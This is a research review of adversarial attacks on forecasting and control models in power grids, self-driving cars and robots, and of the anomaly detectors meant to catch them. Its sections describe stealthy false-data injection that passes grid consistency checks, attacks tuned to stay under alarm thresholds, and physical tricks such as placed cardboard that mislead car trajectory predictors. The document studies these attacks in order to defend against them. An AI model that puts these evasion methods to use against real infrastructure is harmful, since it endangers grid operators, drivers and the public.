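The 17% is probably too high for a real grid. In the model, plants generate enough to meet the forecast, and any excess is wasted unless a battery can store it, whereas real operators turn plants down when demand is lower than expected. The model also ignores the limits of power lines. Li, Wang and colleagues recommend batteries as a defence, but the model's treatment of waste makes them look particularly useful. A battery helped most when forecasts alternated between too high and too low, because it could charge and then discharge. A long run of errors in one direction would leave it full or empty.

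### Wind and solar forecasts

Operators schedule conventional plants to cover demand minus the expected wind and solar power. Overestimating wind power by 500 megawatts therefore leaves them as short of supply as underestimating demand by the same amount.

In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023), Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues attacked two kinds of forecaster by changing the input wind speeds by at most about half a metre per second. One predicts a single wind farm's output from a short series of wind speeds. The other predicts Germany's total wind power output from weather maps with 8,500 points each.

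| Forecaster | Error without attack | Error with random changes | Error with designed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single wind farms | 12.9% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| Germany | 5.2% | 5.2% | 46.2% |

The errors are shares of installed capacity. The German model was much more accurate without an attack but also much easier to manipulate. One likely reason it was easier to manipulate is that it has far more inputs, so many tiny changes added up. According to the power curve of a common turbine, changing the wind speed by half a metre per second should never alter output by more than 10% of capacity, so most of the 46% came from the model's mistakes.

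The attacker could also make the German forecast follow almost any chosen path, even a zigzag. The single-farm model followed such a path only when the attacker could change wind speeds by about 10 metres per second. In those cases, the false wind speeds often had the same shape as the false forecast, which suggests that the model had learned a sensible relation between wind and power.

An error of 46% would be easy to notice. Germany had 63.9 gigawatts of wind capacity in 2021, so the forecast would be wrong by almost 30 gigawatts. Heinrich and colleagues recognise this risk of detection and also test attacks that keep the forecast within a chosen range. The false weather maps might also look odd. *FABLE* criticises earlier attacks on energy forecasts for ignoring the spatial pattern of weather, and an operator might notice if the wind rose at one point on the map and fell at the next for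 no reason.

Heinrich and colleagues don't simulate what a grid operator would do with the false forecasts. Neither do Yang, Liang and colleagues, in *Adversarial false data injection attacks on deep learning-based short-term wind speed forecasting*. They design false weather data by trial and error, using a population of candidate attacks. They assume the attacker has full knowledge of the model, which they admit would be hard to get. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Adversarial Attack on Wind Power Forecasting*, say that most attacks on renewable forecasts aim only for damage, so they may fail where a detector is running.

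Two studies examine how false forecasts affect grid operation. *On Vulnerability of Renewable Energy Forecasting* (2023) uses a 30-bus test network and reports severe economic losses and, in some simulations, a collapse of the grid. Ruan, Yang and colleagues, in *Assessment of spatiotemporally coordinated cyberattacks on renewable energy forecasting*, report similar results on a 39-bus network when the attacker coordinates false data across several sites and hours. Coordination matters because errors at different wind farms partly cancel if some forecasts are too high and others too low. Both test networks are small, however, and whether a simulated grid collapses depends heavily on what the simulated operator can do to prevent it.

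### Restoring power after a blackout

A grid has much less room for error when it is restarting. Operators reconnect customers in stages, and demand is unusually high at first because heaters, refrigerators and other appliances all switch on together. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, model this surge as

P(t) = P₀ · (1 + a · e^(−(t − t₀)/τ))

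where P₀ is normal demand, t₀ is the time of reconnection, a is the size of the surge and τ is how long it takes to fade. For homes in the morning, a is 1.33 and τ is 11.5 minutes. Demand therefore starts at 2.33 times its normal level and falls to about 1.5 times after 11.5 minutes.

The test grid is a local network with 123 buses, which the operator splits into four microgrids that restart separately. Each has two kinds of power source. Grid-following sources produce an amount that the operator fixes in advance, and grid-forming sources adjust their output to balance supply and demand. In the first stage of the restart, a grid-forming source can produce anything up to its maximum. After that, its output can change only by a limited amount between stages, because a larger jump could destabilise the grid's frequency.

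The demand forecaster uses 72 hours of past data. The attacker ranks the weather entries by how strongly they affect the forecast and changes only the top few. Chao and colleagues plan the restoration with the false forecasts, test the plan against actual demand and calculate a restoration impact index:

index = share of demand left without power ÷ smallest number of altered entries that causes a failure

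| Microgrid | Altered entries | Outcome | Demand left without power | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | No failure | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | Fails at stage 3 | 21.6% | 0.036 |
| 3 | 8 | Fails at stage 3 | 1.2% | 0.0015 |
| 4 | 4 | Fails at stage 2 | 81.0% | 0.203 |

The failures happened because the sources couldn't supply the actual demand at the planned settings. The attack didn't change the order in which the operator reconnected customers. In microgrid 4, the first stage succeeded even though the forecast was wrong by 21 kilowatts, because the grid-forming source could make up the difference. In the second stage, the plan allowed for 2,822 kilowatts and actual demand was 2,844. This 22-kilowatt gap was almost the same as in the first stage, but the ramp limit now applied and the stage failed.

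That gap is less than 1% of demand. Forecasts after a blackout could easily be wrong by more than that without an attacker, so the plan for microgrid 4 was already fragile. Chao and colleagues assume that the forecaster is accurate when nobody attacks it, which hides this problem. Their test also holds the grid-following sources at their planned output, whereas a real operator might raise one source's output slightly or leave a building disconnected for a few more minutes. Chao and colleagues suggest using the grid-following sources more in the early stages, so that the grid-forming ones keep some room to adjust.

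The index can also be low for an attack that does a lot of damage. A standard attack that altered 72 entries left 86% of microgrid 4's demand without power, more than the sparse attack did, but its index was only 0.012 because the attacker changed more data. An operator deciding which microgrid to protect should also look at the unserved demand. The small counts of changed entries may be too low, because the published algorithm ranks the entries again at every step. An attack that changes four entries per step could therefore change more than four in total.

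### False readings of the grid's present state

Researchers studied attacks on estimates of the grid's current state before they studied attacks on forecasts. Operators calculate the voltages across the grid from thousands of meter readings, a process called state estimation. Since there are more readings than unknowns, the operator can check whether the readings are consistent with each other. In a simplified linear model, the readings z depend on the state x through a known matrix H, and the operator raises an alarm if the mismatch z − Hx̂ is too large, where x̂ is the estimated state.

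Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed in 2009 how to pass this check. If the attacker adds Hc to the readings, for any vector c, the estimate moves to x̂ + c and the mismatch stays the same:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The false readings are fully consistent with each other, but they describe a state the grid isn't in. The grid's real equations are nonlinear, so the changes an attacker must make to the readings depend on the grid's current state, and the attacker needs more information about the grid. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) describes this as an advantage for the operator.

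The operator knows how much the generators are producing, so the attacker can't easily falsify total demand. Instead, as *A Verifiable Framework for Cyber-Physical Attacks and Countermeasures* (2021) explains, the attack makes demand appear to move from one place to another. Suppose a cheap power plant supplies two towns. Town A needs 70 megawatts, but its line from the cheap plant can carry only 60, so an expensive local plant supplies the other 10. Town B needs 30. The attacker alters the readings so that A appears to need 60 and B 40. The line to A now seems to carry only 50, so the operator shuts the local plant and sends A another 10 megawatts from the cheap one. The line then carries 70 megawatts, 10 more than its limit, though the control room shows 60.

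*A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) credits this kind of attack on dispatch to Yuan and colleagues, and says the attack could force an operator to shed load. It also describes work by Xie and colleagues on using false readings to change electricity prices.

Many of these studies assume a simple optimiser that loads a line up to its limit, as in the example. *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tests the attack against a more realistic operator. Most large grids follow the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working within its limits if any one line or generator fails. The operator simulates these failures and chooses a dispatch that could survive each one, which leaves spare capacity on most lines.

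On an artificial Texas grid with 2,000 buses, an attack designed for the simple optimiser had no effect on its target. The attacker expected to overload a transformer that was running at 77% of its limit. But that limit didn't constrain the real dispatch, so making the transformer look less loaded didn't lead the operator to send more power through it.

Chu and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the operator's software. The attacker still couldn't overload any line in normal operation, even when allowed to falsify local demand by up to 90%. If a particular other line or transformer also failed, the attack overloaded 8 of 25 targets, mostly by less than 10%. A line takes time to overheat at that level, so the operator might fix the problem first. One of these attacks required control of the measurements at more than 800 buses, almost half the grid. Chu and colleagues point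 out that an attacker who could also knock out a line might do more damage by knocking out several instead.

Newer studies vary what the attacker can falsify and how much the attacker knows. In *Impact of Solar Integration on Grid Security* (2025), the attacker falsifies reported solar output as well as demand, but must still know the true demand and the flow on every line. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) considers attackers who know less about the grid. It mainly measures the error in the operator's estimate of where demand is, which does not show that the attack would cause an overload or a higher bill.

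Chu and colleagues' result doesn't directly apply to false forecasts. Their attacker moved demand without changing the total, while a false temperature can change the forecast total and requires access only to a weather feed. The N−1 rule would still help, because it requires the operator to hold enough reserve to replace any one generator that fails. In the Swiss experiment, a 3% reserve was between about 200 and 300 megawatts. If the largest running plant produced 1,000 megawatts, the N−1 rule would require a reserve of 1,000 megawatts. That would cover the 500-megawatt error from a change of 1°F, but not the 1,200-megawatt error from 5°F. Covering the smaller error would use half the reserve, leaving too little to replace the largest plant if it failed.

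## Experiments on vehicles and robots

A self-driving car updates its forecasts and re-optimises its path several times a second. Its software tracks nearby road users with cameras or laser scanners. A predictor estimates where each of them will go over the next few seconds, and a planner chooses the path with the lowest penalty for factors such as collision risk, delay and discomfort. The car then steers, accelerates or brakes to follow that path. With nuScenes, a widely used research collection of recorded city driving, the predictor typically gets four positions for each road user from the last two seconds and forecasts the next six.

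An attacker can change the predicted positions just by driving near the victim in a particular way. Suppose two cars, each 1.7 metres wide, travel side by side in the middle of 3.7-metre lanes, with 2 metres between them. If one car drifts 0.4 metres towards the other in a second, it is still inside its lane. But a predictor that extended the drift in a straight line for six seconds would predict that the car moves 2.4 metres and hits its neighbour. Real predictors are more sophisticated, but they also have to infer drivers' intentions from small movements, because real lane changes start that way.

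### A lane change that never happens

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, designed attacks on trajectory predictors. The attacker starts from a normal recorded path and may move each position by up to 1 metre, a limit small enough that a car in the middle of its lane stays in the lane. Speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration must stay within the usual range for the dataset. The attacker uses an iterated gradient method to search for the path that most increases the forecast error, or that pushes the forecast furthest in a chosen direction.

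The average forecast error rose by 167% across ten combinations of predictor and dataset. In 62% of attacks, the forecast moved by more than half a lane's width, which the researchers thought would probably change the victim's behaviour. These figures measure changes in the forecast, not in the victim's behaviour.

In a case study, the attacker's car drove straight ahead beside the victim, never more than half a metre from its original path. The forecast of its path moved an average of 1.27 metres to the left, compared with 0.18 metres without the attack, and crossed the victim's path. Under planning rules like those of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, the victim would brake at up to 12 m/s² to let the other car in. Few road cars can brake that hard, so this would be an emergency stop, which risks a collision from behind. In a driving simulator, Zhang and colleagues also made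 Apollo 6.0 brake for a false lane change.

The opposite attack hid a real lane change, so the victim recognised it 2.5 seconds late. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 35 metres in that time.

Misleading the predictor for longer is harder. On one dataset, an attack on a single forecast raised the average error by 239%, while an attack on every forecast for three seconds raised it by 142%. The share of forecasts that moved by more than half a lane was 54% in the single-forecast attack and 22% in the longer one. This is because the drifting car, at 0.4 metres per second, uses up its 1 metre of room in two and a half seconds, and the attacker must then straighten up or actually change lanes.

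An attack that only queried the predictor worked about as well as one that used its gradients, because there are few positions to adjust. The attacker has to plan the path before knowing how other traffic will move, but planning with forecasts of that traffic kept 95% of the effect.

### Paths that a real car could drive

A small change to a recorded path can make it impossible to drive. Moving one recorded position by δ, while leaving its neighbours alone, changes the acceleration at that point by 2δ/Δt², where Δt is the time between positions. A 10-centimetre shift changes the acceleration by 0.8 m/s² if the positions are half a second apart. If they are a tenth of a second apart, the change is 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration a top sports car can reach.

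In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) argued that limits based on dataset statistics don't reliably rule out paths a car can't drive. About a tenth of the paths from Zhang and colleagues' method turned more sharply than a car can. With corrected limits, that method barely worked. On a predictor called AgentFormer, the original method raised the average error from 1.83 metres to 2.34, while the corrected one raised it to only 1.88.

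AdvDO changes the driver's controls instead of the positions. It first estimates the acceleration a and the curvature κ of the turn that would produce the recorded path. It then alters these within a car's limits and calculates the new path from the speed v and heading θ:

v_(t+1) = v_t + a_t Δt

θ_(t+1) = θ_t + v_t κ_t Δt

This attack raised AgentFormer's error to 3.39 metres. The predictor was therefore still vulnerable to realistic driving, and Zhang and colleagues' corrected method had failed because its search was weak. Human reviewers judged that only about 4% of the altered paths broke traffic rules.

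Across all the predictors tested, AdvDO increased forecast error by more than 50%. It increased a planning-aware error, which gives more weight to forecasts that affect the car's own plan, by 37%. The second figure is probably lower because some of the extra error involved movements the car could ignore.

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) found that these measurements can also count correct forecasts as errors, because they compare a forecast based on a car's altered past path with the car's original future. Suppose a driver originally turned left, but the altered path brings the car to the junction too fast to turn. A forecast that the car will go straight on would then be right, but the test would count it as a large error. They therefore also required the attacker's future motion to be physically possible and close to the original manoeuvre.

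The experiments used 1,024 left turns in front of or behind an oncoming automated car, recorded in a driving simulator and sampled ten times a second. The table gives the results of attacks designed to maximise the average forecast error.

| What the attacker changes | Average forecast error | Average acceleration or braking | Forecasts that collide with the automated car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 m | 0.5 m/s² | 1.5% |
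| Past positions | 4.05 m | 53 m/s² | 0.7% |
| Past positions, within limits from the dataset | 3.07 m | 49 m/s² | 0.7% |
| Past acceleration and steering | 1.03 m | 1.7 m/s² | 1.4% |
| Past and future acceleration and steering, with the future path constrained | 0.25 m | 0.9 m/s² | 2.1% |

No car can accelerate at 53 m/s², more than five times the acceleration of gravity, so most of the 4-metre error came from movements that would never occur on a road. The limits from the dataset hardly helped, partly because the recordings included crashes with extreme accelerations. With realistic motion and a constrained future, the attack roughly doubled the original error. The error might grow more in longer forecasts, since these covered only 1.2 seconds, compared with six in AdvDO.

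The attack with the largest forecast error also produced the fewest predicted collisions, because it often moved the predicted path well clear of the automated car. A planner would have had less reason to brake than with the correct forecast. Forecast error is therefore a poor measure of danger here too, although the differences in the last column are small.

Schumann and colleagues also designed an attack in which the other driver steers into a collision that the predictor fails to predict. It put more than 70% of the altered paths on a collision course, while the forecasts stayed close to the original, safe turns. In a typical case, the attack changed the past path by at most about 7 centimetres, so much of the danger came from what the driver did after the forecast, which no predictor could have ruled out from past positions. The automated car also kept to its recorded path, so the test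 doesn't show whether it could have braked in time.

### When the car can plan again

Cao and colleagues tested how the false forecasts affected a simulated car. They used two planners, one that followed fixed rules and one that used model predictive control, which plans the next few seconds by solving an optimisation problem. In the open-loop test, the car followed a single six-second plan to the end, while in the closed-loop test it replanned every half second. The table shows the number of failures in 150 scenes.

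| Planner and failure | One six-second plan | New plan every half second |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules: collision | 26 | 12 |
| Model predictive control: collision | 10 | 7 |
| Model predictive control: leaves the road | 43 | 23 |

The rule-based planner kept to the middle of its lane, so it always stayed on the road but couldn't dodge an oncoming car.

Replanning prevented about half of the failures in two of the three rows. The planner could use new positions to correct its plan, and the attacker had to mislead several consecutive forecasts with one continuous path. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. The results also don't include a failure count without the attack, so some failures may have had other causes. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, so a car behind the victim would drive into it where a real driver might have stopped.

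A grid operator has hours to notice a bad day-ahead forecast and start another generator. The simulated car replans every half second, but at 50 km/h it travels about 7 metres between plans. If a false forecast makes it brake for a lane change that doesn't happen, it can speed up again half a second later, unless another vehicle has already hit it from behind. If a false forecast hides a real hazard, the car has less room to stop each time it replans. A crash is also irreversible, whereas an operator can usually reconnect customers after load shedding.

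Many experiments do not test how the vehicle responds. *DTP-Attack*, for example, measures forecast errors and wrongly predicted intentions, but not how a car responds to them. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on automated vehicles, criticises existing work on prediction attacks for showing success at isolated moments without examining whether the effect lasts.

Open-loop tests of planners can also be misleading. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) retrained two planners on artificial dangerous scenes. Retraining on one set of scenes gave the DiffusionDrive planner its lowest collision rate in an open-loop test with hostile traffic, but in a closed-loop simulation it still crashed in 38.8% of cases, no better than before. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) builds a closed-loop test in which a hostile car chooses among realistic paths,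 favouring smooth ones that lead to an early collision. This test measures how a car copes with dangerous driving, whether or not its forecasts are wrong.

### Making a parked car appear to move

An attacker can also create a false path without driving. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) placed two A3-sized sheets of cardboard near a parked Tesla. Laser reflections from the cardboard shifted the Tesla's apparent position and direction. The predictor then predicted that the Tesla would pull out in front of a passing test car.

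The attack, which used cardboard sheets, changed the test car's planned path by more than a metre in 18 of 20 drives at 5 or 10 km/h. Randomly placed sheets never did so in ten drives. They sometimes produced a false forecast, but it pointed away from the car's path. The attack required accurate placement, since moving the sheets by 30 centimetres cut the success rate to one in five.

Lou and colleagues recorded laser readings from real objects but ran them through the driving software afterwards, so no real car braked. They acknowledge that the effect fades once the car passes the point they designed the attack for, so a car that braked there might soon drive on normally.

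In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deceived cameras with a pattern painted on a car. The pattern looks different as the camera's viewing angle changes, which makes the car seem to edge sideways. Over three camera frames, the car's apparent position moved by 0.12, 0.29 and then 0.52 metres on average. The predictor extended this drift into a path that was wrong by about 3 metres.

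Ju and colleagues' pattern caused hard braking (at least 3 m/s²) in 55% of cases with one combination of tracker, predictor and planner and in 62% with another. The highest rate, 87.5%, comes from only eight scenes, and they designed the pattern on the same scenes they used to test it. They added the patterns to recorded images by computer instead of painting a car. A pattern designed for one object detector had little effect on others, so an attacker would need to know which detector the victim used.

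### Controllers without a separate forecast

Some newer driving systems choose among candidate paths directly from camera images, without a separate forecast that an attacker could falsify or an engineer could inspect. In *Off the Rails* (2026), tiny changes to the image make such a system give its highest score to an unsafe path, for example one that continues at speed towards the car in front.

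Safe reinforcement learning replaces the optimiser with a learned policy that turns each observation directly into an action. Training rewards the policy for doing its task while keeping a measure of unsafe behaviour, such as time spent speeding, below a limit.

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, attacked such policies without access to their parameters or any test queries. Their attacker has 20 recordings of safe operation and a similar environment for training. From these, the attacker builds a substitute policy π, a model f that predicts the next observation, and a score ĉ that is high for observations unlike those in the safe recordings. At every step, the attacker solves:

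choose δ to maximise ĉ(f(o, π(o + δ))), with each entry of δ between −ε and ε

The true observation o also goes into f because the attack changes what the policy receives, not the robot's actual position.

In a driving simulation, an attack raised the average number of steps spent speeding from 0.01 to 11.93 per run but lowered the reward only from 256.5 to 246.7. Someone who monitored only the reward could easily miss the attack. The total number of violations can also be misleading. With one simulated drone, stronger attacks caused more violations per step but ended most flights early, which lowered the total.

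Fan and colleagues then tested the attack on a small wheeled robot driving around an indoor track. In this closed-loop test, each false observation changed the robot's movement and therefore its next camera image. Under attack, the robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs, typically about a third of the way through the run. It stayed on the track in all 20 runs without an attack and in all five with random changes of the same size.

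Frequent new observations didn't protect the robot because the attacker altered every one of them, whereas Lou and colleagues' cardboard was designed to mislead the car at a single point on the road. Fan and colleagues didn't try to fool the robot's camera. They changed the numbers that its software had extracted from the camera image, so an attacker would have to break into that software, which requires much deeper access than the cardboard did.

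## Checking inputs and detecting anomalies

An operator can check data before the predictor uses it and keep checking as real outcomes arrive. The checks range from simple rules to trained models, and each misses some attacks.

### Signatures and range rules

Checks can start with weather data, since somebody could intercept or alter it on its way from an outside company, as Chao and colleagues point out. If the weather company signs each file digitally, the operator can tell whether anyone changed it in transit. But a signature doesn't show that the contents are true. A signed feed would still have carried the suspicious readings from the Paris airport thermometer.

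Range rules reject values that can't be right, such as a negative wind speed, solar output at midnight or a temperature that jumps 20 degrees in a minute. They are easy to apply and catch broken sensors and careless attackers, but a careful attacker can keep false values within the rules. In their attack on German price forecasts, Kortmann and Cramer replaced every negative value for demand, wind and solar power with zero, so a rule against negative values would have found nothing. The false temperatures in the Swiss experiment were at most 5°F from the originals, which no sensible range rule would reject.

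### Comparing sources

Suppose three companies forecast tomorrow's temperature, and two of them say 90°F and 91°F. If the operator uses the median, an attacker who controls the third feed can only move the result between 90°F and 91°F. This protection fails if two of the companies rely on the same false reading.

Operators can also compare quantities that normally move together. Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, tested this on a laboratory hydraulic rig with 17 sensors. Their detector learned how the readings usually relate and flagged 82.8% of random changes to a single sensor. A separate model used the same readings to estimate the condition of parts such as the cooler and the pump.

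The researchers then considered an attacker who controls one to four sensors and wants to change one of these estimates. In 64.7% of the combinations they examined, small changes could shift the estimate with almost no effect on the detector. To take a simpler case, suppose a detector checks only the average of two thermometers. An attacker can raise one reading by three degrees and lower the other by three without changing the average, but a predictor that relies mainly on one thermometer will give a different forecast.

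Checking a few sources directly can remove a detector's blind spots. Using crop data from five sources, Chebolu and colleagues found that six of the 31 possible groups of sources allowed a harmful change that the detector would miss. Independently checking fertiliser use reduced this to two groups, and also checking planted acreage reduced it to none.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

When a new reading arrives, the operator can compare it with the earlier forecast for that hour. The difference is the residual, r. The simplest test raises an alarm if a single residual is too large. A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, also catches small errors that persist:

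S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + |r_t| − k)

Suppose k is 2%, and the operator raises an alarm if a single residual exceeds 4% or if S exceeds 5%. A steady error of 3% never sets off the single-hour alarm, but it adds one percentage point to S every hour and sets off the CUSUM alarm in the sixth hour. An attacker who keeps the error below 2% sets off neither alarm.

Residual tests can also detect false inputs too late to prevent a mistake. If somebody falsifies the temperature forecast for tomorrow, the error in the demand forecast appears only tomorrow, after the operator has drawn up the day-ahead schedule. The alarm can then only help the operator correct the schedule.

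Engineers often set the threshold by assuming that ordinary errors follow a normal distribution. Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks*, warn that this can produce far more false alarms than intended. They propose thresholds that keep the rate below the chosen limit for a whole family of distributions. For a single residual, a false-alarm rate of 1% requires a threshold of about 2.6 standard deviations if errors are normal. Guaranteeing that rate for every distribution requires 10, by Chebyshev's inequality. The higher threshold lets an attacker push the residual almost four times as far without an alarm.

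### Learned detectors

*Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for large forecasting models that accept inputs of any length. It splits recent readings into two halves, such as odd and even hours, makes a forecast from each and compares the forecasts. Ordinary data should give similar forecasts. False data that an attacker has tuned for the full series should have a different effect when half the values are missing.

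The detector's threshold was set to reject about 1% of clean inputs. In tests, it rejected between 0% and 7.2% of them and missed between 0% and 8.7% of attacks, depending on the dataset and forecasting model. These rates are rough because each test used only about 65 to 135 clean series. If an attacker raised every reading by the same amount, both forecasts would probably rise together and still agree, so the detector would miss the attack.

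*Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun et al., 2026) combines six small models that use different evidence, such as the time of day or how well the forecaster predicts the latest readings from earlier ones. The best of the tested ways to combine this evidence caught 96.2% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean inputs. The anomaly detector that comes with TimeGPT, a commercial forecasting model, did much worse on the same kinds of attack. That comparison favours the new detector because it was trained on labelled attacks, whereas TimeGPT's flags values outside its predicted range.

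### How many alarms are real

When attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a detector checks the data every hour, attacks affect 10 of the 8,760 hours in a year, and the detector catches 90% of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it raises 9 real alarms and about 88 false ones, so about 9% of its alarms are real.

| False-alarm rate | Attacked hours detected | False alarms a year | Real alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
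|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 88 | 9 | 9% |
| 2.2% | 96.2% | 193 | 9.6 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 9 | 9 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 9 | 5 | 36% |

The second row uses the rates from Shi and colleagues. In their own test, 96.9% of alarms were real because attacks made up a large part of the data.

Waiting for two alarms in a row before responding would reduce the number of false alarms. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 1% would produce two in a row less than once a year. Real forecasting errors tend to last for several hours, for instance when a storm arrives early, so the improvement would be smaller. Waiting would also delay the operator's response by an hour.

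Another remedy is to raise the threshold, but *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) notes that this lets a hidden attacker do more harm. It suggests changing the threshold at random from time to time, so that an attacker can't rely on the most lenient setting. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) weighs the damage expected before detection against the cost of false alarms. If each investigation costs €500, raising the threshold to cut false alarms from 88 to 9 a year saves about €39,500. This is worthwhile only if the additional attacks missed each year cost less than that.

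### Attacks that raise no extra alarms

Let q_t be the detector's score in hour t, b the alarm threshold and α the normal false-alarm rate:

α = P(q_t > b, without an attack)

An attack is stealthy if

P(q_t > b, during the attack) ≤ α

*A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes zero-alarm attacks, which always keep the score at or below b, from hidden attacks, which set off alarms at the usual rate. A long zero-alarm attack can look suspicious because the usual false alarms stop. A detector with an hourly false-alarm rate of 1% normally raises about seven false alarms in four weeks. If they are independent, the chance of none is about 0.1%.

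Some attackers need to hide only briefly. *High-Confidence Attack Detection via Wasserstein-Metric Computations* (2020) calls an attack M-step stealthy if it stays below the detection threshold for M steps. An attacker who falsifies a day-ahead forecast, for example, has to avoid detection only until it is too late to start another generator.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, use stealth in place of the perturbation budget ε. Their attacker solves:

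choose δ to maximise the average of ‖m(z + δ) − c‖², subject to δ being stealthy

One paper argues that real attackers worry more about being detected than about how much they change the inputs. Its predictor is a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of past readings and updates it as new ones arrive. The model forecasts one customer's electricity use for the next 12 hours from the previous 84 hours. The attacker knows the predictor and the detector, and uses the gradient to alter the readings in ways that increase the forecast error, stopping just before the detector raises an alarm.

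One of the two detectors tested was an autoencoder, which compresses the readings to two numbers, tries to rebuild them and raises an alarm if the rebuilt readings differ too much from the originals. The other raises an alarm if the forecast error is too large. Before each test, the predictor was retrained on attacks designed to avoid that detector. Without an attack, the average forecast error was about 46 kilowatts in both cases.

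| Detector | False alarms | Size of the undetected attack | Average error under attack | Error per unit of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 4–5 a month | 634 | 225 kW | 0.35 |
| Forecast error | 2–3 a year | 236 | 108 kW | 0.46 |

Compared with the test on forecast error, the autoencoder allowed a much larger attack, which caused twice as much error, and it also raised about 20 times as many false alarms. On these figures, an operator should prefer the test on forecast error. Anand and Pappas conclude that the autoencoder gives better protection because the attacker causes less error per unit of attack, but a stealthy attacker has no reason to make the attack smaller than the detector allows.

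### Judging a detector by the worst undetected damage

The comparison suggests judging a detector by the most damage an attacker can do without raising the alarm rate. Control engineers have done this for some time. *Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies for Stochastic Control Systems* (2018) treats finding the worst undetected impact as a maximisation problem, and mentions earlier work that used zero-alarm attacks to compare CUSUM with other detectors. On the hydraulic rig, a detector that caught most random changes still missed many targeted ones, which also supports this approach.

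The worst attack may still be unknown. Anand and Pappas also designed an attack that doesn't use the predictor's parameters. It scales the recent readings up or down by as much as the forecast-error detector should allow. On data about daily births in the United States, this simple attack caused an average error of 922, compared with 380 for the gradient attack. On San Francisco traffic data, it caused almost four times as much error as the gradient attack. The attacker does need to know the alarm threshold and have a good estimate of the values being forecast. Still, an operator who had tested only the gradient attack would have badly underestimated the risk. A better attack could also reverse the ranking of the two detectors in the table.

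A large forecast error may also do no damage, as when an attacker raises all of a factory's price forecasts equally. The measure therefore has to include the decision. Chebolu and colleagues calculate the smallest response from the detector that an attacker must cause for each unit of harm:

Γ = the smallest ‖Jb‖ among changes b for which u · b = 1

Here b is the attacker's change, J describes how the detector's measurements respond to it, and u describes how the harmful estimate responds. A small Γ means the attacker can do harm almost undetected. For one pair of sensors, Γ was more than 400 times as large for the estimate of the cooler's condition as for that of the accumulator, a part that stores pressure. A detector could therefore be adequate for one decision and poor for another based on the same data.

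Chebolu and colleagues used Γ to decide which combinations of sensors and estimates to test first. Ten tests in that order found a median of four cases in which an attack caused a falsely reassuring estimate without triggering an alarm. Testing in random order found none, and starting with the cases closest to an alarm found two. But ranking the combinations only by how strongly the sensors affected the estimate also found four, so most of the benefit seems to have come from considering the decision rather than the detector. Γ describes only small changes, and it had almost no correlation with the harm from attacks when the researchers pooled different operating conditions.

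The worst damage an attack can do undetected remains the most useful test of a detector against a skilled attacker, provided that the operator measures the harm caused by the resulting decisions and tries several kinds of attack. It shouldn't be the only test, because broken sensors and clumsy attackers are probably more common, and a detector that an expert could evade may still catch them.

### When the attacker knows the detector

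An attacker who knows the detector can treat avoiding it as one more constraint on the attack. Naveiro's attacker did this by making a supermarket's sales figures decline gradually, which did not trigger the monitor. If the detector is a neural network, the attacker can use its gradient to find input changes that lower the alarm score.

A moving-target defence keeps changing the detector so that the attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, tested one against false meter readings that pass the grid's usual consistency check. They made ten copies of a neural network that detects such readings, randomly changed the parameters of each copy, and retrained each on different data. They also trained six of the copies on examples of evasive attacks. The ten models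 vote on each set of readings, and the operator regularly replaces them all. In simulations of a 14-bus grid, the models detected 94.2% of attacks designed to evade the original network.

The researchers then added physical changes to the grid. Some power lines have devices that can adjust their reactance, which affects how power divides between lines. After an adjustment, readings that fit the old grid may not fit the new one. Small adjustments alone detected only 9% of the attacks on the 14-bus grid. Combined with a changing pool of models, they detected more than 99% and raised generation costs by only 0.1%. Larger adjustments could detect more than 99% of attacks without the pool, but raised costs by 1.6%.

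Four fixed defences detected none of the attacks in the same study, but the comparison favours the pool because the attacker knew the fixed defences' current settings and only the pool's original network. The 94.2% therefore depends on replacing the models before an attacker can learn about them. An attacker might also train a similar pool and design false readings that fool most of it. An operator could also use a changing pool of models against false weather data, but adjusting power lines wouldn't help because it doesn't affect the temperature.

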